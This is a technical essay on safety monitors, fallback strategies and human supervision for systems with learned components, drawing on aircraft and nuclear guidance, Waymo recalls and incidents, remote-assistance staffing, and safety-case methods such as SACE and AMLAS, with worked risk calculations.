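ASTM F3269, an ASTM International standard practice for aircraft, applies the same idea under the name run-time assurance. It covers aircraft with complex functions, meaning those that are hard to verify by conventional methods. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with preset limits, and a switch passes control to a recovery function when the aircraft is about to exceed one. Developers verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions to the level that the hazard requires, so the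 safety argument depends less on the complex function. Since an aircraft can't stop in the air, recovery has to be a manoeuvre. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, for example, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up when its predicted path comes too close to the terrain.

Simplex leaves the complex controller alone until the system nears the boundary. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a method that instead keeps a safe fallback available during normal operation. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a program plans the next few seconds, carries out the first action and plans again. The fallback-safe version makes two plans each time, both beginning with the same action. The first uses the learned perception system to pursue the task, and the second reaches a safe state without relying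 on that system. If the monitor raises an alarm, the machine follows the second plan, which it has already made.

A fast approach to the vans might leave the car without a valid escape plan, so the program would have to choose a slower approach. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They used conformal prediction to calibrate the monitor to detect when perception errors exceed what the planner can tolerate. The resulting guarantee needs calibration data from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, but calibration took far less data than retraining the perception network. Developers still have to find an escape plan that works without learned perception, which is easier on an empty taxiway than in traffic.

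### The time available

With any of these designs, detection, decision and manoeuvre together must take less time than the event takes to cause harm:

*t*(detection) + *t*(decision) + *t*(manoeuvre) < *t*(harm).

For a car, *t*(harm) is the time until impact at the current speed, counted from when the sensors could first register the danger. The manoeuvre time is how long before that impact the manoeuvre has to begin. For braking to a stop, it is the brake delay plus *v* / (2*b*). The term *v* / (2*b*) is half the time the braking takes, because a braking car covers the remaining distance more slowly than it would at its current speed.

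The table applies the condition to an obstacle that becomes visible 25 metres ahead. It assumes that the monitor needs half a second, including a wait for three suspicious frames, and that wet asphalt reduces braking to 4 m/s².

| | 50 km/h, dry | 40 km/h, dry | 50 km/h, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.50 s | 0.50 s | 0.50 s |
| Decision | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Brake delay | 0.30 s | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
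| Braking, *v* / (2*b*) | 0.99 s | 0.79 s | 1.74 s |
| **Time needed** | **1.89 s** | **1.69 s** | **2.64 s** |
| **Time to harm** | **1.80 s** | **2.25 s** | **1.80 s** |
| Result | Hits at 15 km/h | Stops 6 m short | Hits at 35 km/h |

On the dry road, a monitor 0.2 seconds faster would prevent the collision at 50 km/h. On the wet road, even instant detection would not prevent it, and the car must already be travelling at no more than about 39 km/h when the obstacle appears. Developers who find that the condition fails should therefore check which term dominates before spending money on a better monitor.

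Pulling over takes longer than braking, perhaps ten seconds. During that time the car has to find a gap and a free space, often with the same perception system that caused the alarm. One solution is to slow down immediately and then begin pulling over.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping after an alarm is safe only if the car stops in a safe place. A car creates a new hazard if it stops on a level crossing, in front of a fire engine, or in a motorway lane just beyond a crest. A driver who follows at 100 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop. If the crest hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 metres away, the cars collide at about 55 km/h. In this case the system should keep the car moving slowly until it reaches an exit or a wide shoulder, provided that it can still steer reliably.

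Even stopping on a highway shoulder has risks, because a driverless truck has nobody to place warning triangles behind it. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) mentions a US exemption that lets operators of these trucks use warning beacons on the cab when a truck stops there.

A fleet adds another problem, because cars with the same software may all stop at once and block the streets, as robotaxis did in San Francisco during a power cut. Bad weather can also cause this. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in the city in November 2026 because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and that the company paused its service.

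Shutting down a reactor has drawbacks too. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators, describes a hypothetical AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. Needless turbine shutdowns then become more frequent, causing reactor shutdowns that each place a demand on the safety systems. A monitor with many false alarms could have the same effect if each alarm triggered a shutdown.

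Developers should therefore choose a minimal risk condition for each part of the ODD and test how the car reaches it. For the motorway, the tests would need to include a blocked shoulder and traffic behind the car.

### Regions and recovery paths in the nuclear guidance

Adelard's March 2026 report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes how monitors and responses work together around a learned component. Adelard adds behaviour monitors to the familiar monitors for inputs (environment monitors) and for the model's internal state (health monitors). Behaviour monitors check the component's outputs against fixed limits, for example with a geofence around a vehicle or an interlock that keeps a cooling valve within a set range.

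The limits on behaviour matter most, because Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution errors. It also warns that a model's internal confidence value is not a probability and should not be used in reliability calculations. A health monitor usually depends on the learned component, so it has many of the same weaknesses.

Adelard's architecture has three regions. The operational envelope contains the conditions expected in normal use. In the safe region, the system causes no danger, whether or not it does its job. The supplier defines the effective region as the conditions in which specifications and tests indicate that the system does its job. Isolated failures may still occur there. The operational envelope should lie within both the safe and effective regions.

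The right response to a problem depends on which of these regions the system has left. In an invented example, a camera-guided vehicle moves waste containers along fenced lanes, normally in at least 200 lux of light. Tests have shown that it steers correctly down to 100 lux.

| Problem | Operational envelope | Effective region | Safe region | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp fails and the light drops to 150 lux | Outside | Inside | Inside | Continue, record the fault and replace the lamp |
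| The light drops to 50 lux in an empty lane | Outside | Outside | Inside | Stop and ask a person to move the vehicle |
| The vehicle heads for an open gate with workers behind it | Outside | Outside | Outside | A guard that works without the camera cuts the power |

In the first case, the system tolerates the problem and can recover by itself. Adelard expects monitors to intervene when a problem compromises effectiveness or safety. The boundaries are much harder to define for a camera image than for a light level, and tight boundaries reduce the benefit of using AI.

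Sometimes engineers can limit the system so that no output of the learned component can cause harm, for instance by physically limiting the flow through a valve. The system then needs no alarm to stay safe. But Adelard points out that a random number generator would be equally safe behind such limits, so the developers still have to show that the learned component is worth having.

If the AI proposes a plan instead of acting immediately, conventional software may be able to check the plan first, perhaps by running it on a digital twin (a simulation of the actual plant). This check takes too long for a car in traffic.

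Adelard considers a conventional backup unlikely in most cases, because a conventional program that could do the job would already be doing it. It therefore expects the system to hand over to a person. This objection is weaker against Simplex, because the simple controller only needs to reach a safe state, not do the AI's job. For example, a braking program can stop a car without being able to drive it to its destination.

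The nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise that the best way to manage AI failures in many applications may be to deploy the simplest possible technology alongside the AI, so that unknown failures can't cause harm. Engineers can list nearly all the ways a relay or a mechanical stop can fail, which nobody can do for a neural network. The regulators add that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system, in which case the simplest adequate option is to leave it out.

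The paper's strongest caution is about AI whose output nobody can check in time, such as a program that optimises reactor control. In such cases, either the AI has to work properly or more robust components have to mitigate its failures. The paper's principles are not binding. They are easiest to follow when one simple action is nearly always safe, such as dropping a reactor's control rods into the core. Waymo's cars, by contrast, needed several different actions in 2026, not all of them simple.

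### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Sixteen days earlier, another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water, Traffic Technology Today reports.

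In the April flood, the system detected the hazard, but the car continued under a tighter limit when it needed to stop. In the accident formula *e* × *f* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*], this failure counts toward *b*, the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. A monitor with a lower miss rate *m* would not have prevented it. The filing doesn't explain why the car drove on. Waymo's World Model can generate flooded streets, but the filing contains nothing about the training data, so it doesn't show whether the driving system trained on any such scenes or whether more of them would have changed its response.

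Waymo changed the fleet's operating limits the same day, adding tighter weather controls and new maps to all 3,791 affected cars to keep them away from fast roads when and where floods were more likely. This interim remedy reduces *e*, the number of events, but doesn't change *f*, *m* or *b* for a car that does meet a flood. In its recall letter, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and asked for a description of it.

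A month later, a storm in Atlanta showed the limits of the interim remedy. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that streets had flooded before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The time condition also applies to a fleet. The operator has to learn of the danger, decide what to do and get its cars off the roads before the water arrives. Waymo added that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer the newspaper's question about floods without rain, such as one from a burst water main, which weather controls alone would miss.

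One of the newspaper's videographers was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times during the storm. The car first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church car park, so its attempt to reach a minimal risk condition caused the problem. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out. Later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then got stuck under a bridge in the lane with more water. The normal speed suggests that the car had not detected the flood, but a passenger's account can't rule out that it detected the water and ignored it. Waymo then paused its service in six cities, which is a much broader restriction than avoiding certain fast roads.

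### Closed freeways and police signals

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April were detection failures, in which the cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo says these cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, but it does not say which applied to each car.

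A car that fails to recognize a construction zone needs a different fix from one that recognizes it but gives it too little weight. Waymo's June software update addressed both problems. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it may be in a construction zone, so uncertain detection now triggers a mild response. The company changed its operations to avoid planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

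The June update did not solve the problem, because the failures continued after it. A second recall, filed on 19 November, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. Three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The published accounts don't show how many of these events were failures of detection. They also don't give the number of closures that the fleet passed safely, so we can't calculate whether the update lowered the failure rate.

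On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The ban remains until the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This withdrawal is easier to enforce than one for floods because freeways, unlike flash floods, can be mapped in advance.

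Waymo's other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in the collision that led to the recall, a car followed an officer's directions, and then its view of the officer was briefly blocked. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, adds that the car had stopped on the officer's signal on 8 May. It moved off once it lost sight of the officer and the junction looked clear, and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

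If this account is right, the car detected the signal and responded correctly but ended the response too soon. Waymo cars failed in a similar way at stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they stopped for buses with flashing red lights, then moved off before the lights went out or the stop arm folded back. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations that led NHTSA to open a new inquiry in November 2026 happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix.

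A fallback therefore needs a rule for when to end as well as when to start. It is safer to end a stop on positive evidence, such as an officer's wave or a folded stop arm, than on the absence of a danger signal, which may only be hidden. If no such evidence appears within a set time, the system should ask a person. Developers can test this by hiding the officer behind a passing lorry for one, five and thirty seconds.

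After the June recall, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the repeated failures cast doubt on the credibility of Waymo's validation process. He also asked why Waymo had not treated the quick fixes as recalls from the start. The closed-lane incidents in the autumn strengthen his criticism, although they don't show whether the tests were too few, too similar to the original events or too dependent on simulation.

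## Using human supervisors when the data runs out

Many fallbacks end with a request to a person. How much that person can help depends on the job the developers have given them and on whether they are free when the request arrives.

### Four supervisory roles

A supervisor can watch the system continuously, answer its requests, approve actions that it proposes, or take over the controls.

| Role | What the person must see | Time available | If nobody responds |
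|---|---|---|---|
| Watching continuously | The whole scene and what the system is about to do | Until it is too late to prevent harm, often under two seconds in traffic | The system carries on |
| Answering requests | The question and current images that contain the answer | As long as the machine can safely wait | The machine waits, decides for itself or goes to a minimal risk condition |
| Approving actions | The proposed action and everything it could affect | As long as the machine can safely wait | The action should not happen |
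| Taking over | Everything a driver or operator needs, with very little delay | The warning time before the system stops coping | The machine needs a fallback of its own |

The last column matters most for unexpected events. A car that needs a person to approve its actions stays where it is if that person falls asleep, whereas a car that a person watches continuously keeps driving unsupervised.

Driverless vehicle companies mostly use people to answer requests or approve actions. Seven companies answered questions about this from US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that the remote assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks give only information or advice. If no assistant responds, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility told Markey that its assistants can suggest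 or approve driving choices outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the vehicle can still reject, adjust or delay these choices.

Some companies also let remote staff take limited control of a car. Tesla's remote staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo has a tool that lets a remote assistant move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in its February reply that it had used the tool only in training.

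Transmission delays are easier to tolerate at low speeds. The senator's office found average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. If video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the person and the command takes as long to return, a car travels 2.7 metres at 10 mph (16 km/h) and 8.3 metres at 50 km/h, before counting the person's reaction time. A quarter of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for an answer. Waymo says its assistants answer in a matter of seconds on average, so most of the delay comes from the person and the queue.

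### When nobody can check the output in time

The nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC divide AI uses into four regions by how independently the AI acts and how much its failure could affect safety.

| | People make decisions with the AI's help | The AI acts with little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Region 1: developers may have more flexibility | Region 2: people may have less time to respond to faults |
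| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3: people can check the output before anyone acts on it, as when AI helps to design a safety system | Region 4: people may be unable to check the output in time, as when AI optimises reactor control |

The regulators drew up this scheme for nuclear plants, but it also shows why a supervisor can help a car in some situations but not others. Suppose a car has stopped behind a broken-down van and needs a supervisor's permission to cross a solid line and pass it. The supervisor can study the images first, so the decision belongs in region 3. If the same car is driving at 50 km/h and a child appears 25 metres ahead, the decision to brake belongs in region 4. As in the earlier timing example, impact is 1.8 seconds away and the car has to start braking about 1.3 seconds before it, which leaves a supervisor half a second to see the child, understand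 the danger and act.

Developers can therefore make supervision more useful by having the machine slow down or stop before it requests human input. If stopping is safe, this moves the decision from region 4 to region 3. Even in region 3, the regulators call for robust checks, because an unnoticed error could seriously affect safety. They also warn that the same AI could fail in the same way at several reactors.

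Adelard's report for the UK regulator names three main factors that determine how much human oversight a system needs and how much is possible.

- The criticality of the function. Oversight should be proportionate to the risk from a failure and to how well the system tolerates one. For some highly critical functions, AI is probably not an option.
- The level of autonomy. The more independently the AI acts, the harder it is for people to detect and control its failures. Oversight of fast, autonomous decisions may amount to reviewing logs afterwards, so developers may have to reduce the autonomy.
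- The interface between the person and the AI. It includes procedures and logs as well as screens, and determines whether an operator can find out why the system behaved as it did.

Adelard also distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human in command, the AI acts only on request. A human in the loop mediates all or key decisions, and a human on the loop supervises and intervenes when necessary. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for most nuclear uses.

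A human supervisor has to notice an error before they can stop it. Suppose a diagnosis model reports normal operation during a slow boron dilution. An operator notices the neutron count creeping up, suspects a problem, and tells the shift supervisor. A coolant sample confirms that the model is wrong. The operators then stop the flow of diluted water, and engineers can investigate and correct the model later. This works only if the operator can see the neutron count separately from the model's diagnosis, and if the accident is slow enough to leave time for a sample. Adelard notes that noticing such problems depends greatly on experience, and that operators should challenge the system even if some of their suspicions prove unfounded.

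### Takeovers, vigilance and over-reliance

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between a request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found an average of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres in 2.7 seconds, so an average driver would respond too late to avoid the child 25 metres ahead.

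A driver can take over quickly but unsafely, for example by grabbing the wheel within a second and swerving into a lane without checking whether it is clear. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points to earlier findings that mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well a driver takes over. Much of this research uses driving simulators, where participants know that a mistake can't hurt anyone. Recordings from real roads avoid this problem, but many drivers intervene without a request from the car, and in those cases researchers have no starting point for measuring takeover time.

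A safety case must also account for the slowest responses. If 5% of drivers need more than seven seconds to respond, a system that gives seven seconds' warning has a fallback failure probability *b* of at least 0.05, even if the average driver responds in under three seconds.

Continuous watching has a different weakness, because people can miss more signals the longer they watch. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiment, people watched a clock-like display for two hours and had to report occasional double jumps of its pointer. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Those signals came many times an hour. In the invented accident calculation, an unexpected event occurs once every 100,000 hours, which is longer than a 40-year working life at 2,000 hours a year. About 45% of supervisors would therefore never meet one, and few would meet more than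 two. They would have to practise on simulated or staged events, which could leave the same gaps in their training as in the model's.

People who approve a system's suggestions may also rely on them too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

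A person who approves suggestions is therefore not an independent check. If supervisors of other systems behaved like the experienced radiologists, they would fail to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. The figure may not apply to traffic, where the right answer is often clearer than in a mammogram. Developers can measure the rate for their own supervisors by mixing known errors into the real requests. If there is time, they could also have the supervisor judge the scene before seeing the system's suggestion.

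### A wrong answer about a school bus

A system can also rely too much on its supervisor. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. There was no crash.

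The car had stopped correctly, but the supervisor's answer led it to break the law. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The senator's office says the supervisor may have seen outdated information because of a slow connection. It is also possible that the images did not show the lights clearly, since a flashing light is dark part of the time. The supervisor was in the United States, so this case is not evidence that using supervisors abroad is dangerous.

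All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. This safeguard is weak in the cases where a vehicle needs advice. A car can reject a path that would take it into a cyclist it has detected, but if it requests help because it cannot determine whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

A wrong "Yes" only delays the car, but a wrong "No" could kill a child, so developers could require two people to agree before the car passes a possible school bus. If each person wrongly cleared one bus in 200 and their errors were independent, both would wrongly clear the same bus only once in 40,000 cases. But they would see the same images, so the real rate would probably be much higher. Developers could get a more independent check by requiring the car's sensors to confirm that the stop arms have folded back.

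### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

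Waymo's later filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began to return cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above normal and assistants took longer to respond. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the remaining cars.

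The cars recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. After over 96% of these stops, the cars eventually drove on by themselves, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but Waymo's figure counts stops, about two per car on average. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic or other factors caused some of the stops. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company declined to tell city officials how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so neither figure measures how much disruption they caused.

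According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, and that state law required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds starting in July 2026. Waymo told officials that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline.

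Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo blames the delays on the backlog of requests and does not mention lost connections. But a larger disaster could easily cut off the supervisors just when many cars need them, and more staff would not help.

### How many people are enough

This can happen even to a company whose staffing looks generous. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car makes one request every two hours, and a person needs one minute to answer it. That is 1,000 minutes of work every 120 minutes, enough to occupy about 8 people, and the company has 15 on each shift. If the cars make their requests independently, a standard queueing formula shows that only about 3% of requests have to wait.

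Then a power cut makes every car request help once within ten minutes. The 15 people answer 150 requests in that time, leaving 850. Clearing those takes another 57 minutes, even if no car makes another request. If the unfamiliar situation also doubles the time per answer, they answer only 75 requests in the first ten minutes and need about two hours for the rest.

To answer all 1,000 one-minute requests within 15 minutes of the first, the company would need 67 people, eight times as many as the normal workload requires. The average number of requests is therefore a poor basis for staffing. An unexpected event can affect every car in an area at once, and cars with the same software are likely to send the same question. A safety case that uses the supervisors' normal response time for *b* would be wrong during such an event.

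Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all 70 had been free to help the 829 cars in San Francisco, they could have given each car a one-minute answer in about 12 minutes. But the cars met dark signals repeatedly, and if each of the 7,000 crossings had required a one-minute confirmation, the answers would have occupied all 70 people for 100 minutes. The real number of requests is unknown because Waymo and the other six companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars ask for help.

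Philip Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, called the stoppages an apparent "operational management failure" in handling so many requests at once. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. The company says it has also improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not give officials any numbers.

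These changes should help in the next power cut but may not help with an event nobody has listed, such as an earthquake that leaves unfamiliar debris on hundreds of streets. An alert for any sudden rise in requests, whatever their subject, would cover more events. Fleet operators can also limit the number of cars to what the people on duty can support. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote in its reply to the senator that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer cars available or call in more staff if needed.

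The order in which assistants answer the cars also matters. According to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants who handle each car separately might clear one to move while another still blocks it. They could free more cars by starting with those at the head of a queue or in the path of an ambulance.

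A single instruction to many cars is the fastest way to clear a backlog. Waymo can now send instructions directly to its cars in a widespread outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. But a mistake like the one in Austin would then affect cars across the whole area instead of just one. Operators could reduce this risk by having a second person check the instruction and by sending it to a few cars first.

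## Arguing the fallback in a safety case

A safety case has to connect the evidence about data, monitors, fallbacks and supervisors to a claim about the whole system. For the car on the street with the parked vans, the claim might be that it causes at most 20 accidents of any severity per million hours, including when it meets something missing from its data. The developers can divide this into six smaller claims.

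1. The developers have stated the limits within which the learned model may drive.
2. The data is adequate inside those limits.
3. The car detects when it leaves the limits, or when it meets an event that the data does not represent.
4. The fallback takes effect before the event causes harm.
5. The fallback is safe in the place and conditions where the car uses it.
6. False alarms do not add an unacceptable risk.

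### Stating the limits and justifying the data

The evidence for the stated limits is a list of measurable conditions, with an analysis that connects each one to possible accidents. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a method from the University of York, begins with this work. Developers describe where the system will operate, what it can do on its own, and the situations where it must make a decision. For each decision, they list the options and compare the real state of the world with how the system represents it. On the example street, the car may treat a box as empty when a child is inside, so driving over it is a hazardous option.

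Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, tried SACE on a hypothetical AI system for a robotic glovebox, a sealed container in which robot arms handle radioactive samples. Operators control the pressure, humidity and lighting inside, so only a few environmental conditions could make a decision dangerous. But the team found no guidance in SACE on how to show that it had considered every relevant condition, so it relied on peer review. Reviewers with similar experience can easily overlook the same conditions, and a street has far more of them than a glovebox.

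York has a separate method for the data, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which covers only the learned component. Its six stages deal with the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a standard pattern of claims and attach their evidence. AMLAS sets four criteria for data.

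- Relevance: the data resembles what the component will receive in operation.
- Completeness: the data includes the conditions that could affect the component, for every class of object.
- Accuracy: errors in recording, processing and labelling stay within acceptable limits.
- Balance: there are enough examples of each class.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate these criteria with a detector for British stop signs. The images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that don't exist in the UK. They describe the conditions with six features, such as rain, fog and glare, each with three or four values. This makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that can occur. Too few images show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

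A reviewer should look closely at that last step. The synthetic images improve completeness by filling the empty places in the table, but they are relevant only if they resemble what the car's camera records in heavy rain. Developers can check completeness by counting, but they need real recordings to check relevance. AMLAS requires them to consider the gap between the samples and the real environment, but Paterson and colleagues list the safety justification for the data criteria among their open questions.

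AMLAS also requires a separate set of verification data, collected independently of the developers to try to make the model fail. This set may contain many more difficult cases than normal operation does. But if the independent team uses the same simulator, its data will have the same omissions as the developers' data.

For cars, developers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Paterson and colleagues, it includes the verification and validation of learned components, and AMLAS has supported its development. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor AMLAS covers the whole vehicle, so developers have to combine them with a system-level method such as SACE or ISO 21448.

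### Detecting the problem and reaching safety

The main evidence for detection is the monitor's miss rate on withheld types of anomaly. AMLAS adds a log in which developers record the hardware, sensors, software libraries and inputs they expect in deployment. They also record how the system will detect that it is outside its safe scope. They then check the real system against the log and repeat tests on that system. For example, they may have to compress a model to fit the car's computer by storing its parameters less precisely, which can make the model less accurate. Compression may also change the internal values that a monitor uses, so the developers should retest the monitor too.

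The weak point is again that the tests include only anomalies that somebody thought of, so a 5% miss rate on them may not hold for events nobody has imagined.

To show that the fallback takes effect in time, developers need a time budget based on worst-case delays. Paterson and colleagues similarly use the car's maximum speed and worst braking performance to derive their requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of frames once the car is within 80 metres of it. A stop sign doesn't move, but nobody knows how quickly an unlisted event will cause harm. Developers can partly avoid this problem by limiting the car's speed so that it can stop within the distance its sensors show to be clear. The evidence is then about stopping distance and applies to any solid object the sensors register ahead.

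SACE has a separate stage for operation outside the intended context. Developers define a minimum risk strategy, validate it, and demonstrate that the system follows it. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, give the example of a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond where spent nuclear fuel is stored. Whiskers around the robot press switches when they touch something, and the switches cut the power to its propellers. A cleverer robot could steer around the obstacle, but this guard is so simple that engineers can make strong claims about how it behaves and how often it fails. The safety case includes no safety claim about the learned parts, which only need to avoid triggering the guard so often that it wears out or the operators disable it.

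Even this fallback is not entirely safe. Anderson and Dennis list an irretrievable robot as a separate hazard, so a full safety case would also have to explain how people recover a robot that has lost power. On roads, the event that triggers the alarm can make the fallback dangerous, as when the Waymo car in Atlanta pulled over into a flooded car park. Tests in good weather would not reveal this danger.

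Developers need to know how often false alarms occur and how often one causes harm. An average can be misleading if false alarms tend to happen at the worst moments. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The Airbus A300 had stalled repeatedly and was rolling violently. A monitor classed roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, so it registered a data fault and triggered a reset. This temporarily blanked the pilots' screens while they were trying to recover. The same reset would have been far less dangerous in normal flight, when the aircraft would not have rolled fast enough to trigger it.

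### Adding up the risk per hour

The earlier accident formula needs another term for false alarms:

accidents per hour = *e* × *f* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*] + *r* × *h*,

where *r* is the number of false alarms per hour and *h* is the probability that one causes harm.

In an invented example, the car meets 0.001 unfamiliar events per hour, a rate that could be estimated from a log of past surprises. The model's output is dangerous in 20% of these events, the monitor misses 5% of the dangerous cases, and the fallback fails after 2% of the correct alarms. The car also has 0.1 false alarms per hour, and one in 100,000 of them causes harm. The last column shows what happens if the monitor misses half of the dangerous cases instead of 5%.

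| Cause of the accident | Per hour, 5% missed | Per hour, 50% missed |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses a dangerous output | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| The monitor raises an alarm, but the fallback fails | 0.0000038 | 0.000002 |
| A false alarm causes harm | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| **Total** | **0.0000148** | **0.000103** |

The car causes 14.8 accidents per million hours at the lower miss rate, which meets the criterion of 20, but 103 at the higher one. A perfect fallback would reduce that 103 only to 101, so work on the fallback would be largely wasted.

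A monitor could easily miss this many cases if it shares the model's training data. Suppose the simulator contains thousands of cardboard boxes, all of them empty and labelled as litter. The model learns to classify boxes as litter, and the monitor learns to treat them as familiar. When a child crosses the road inside a box, the model gives a dangerous output and the monitor raises no alarm, both because the training data contained no occupied boxes.

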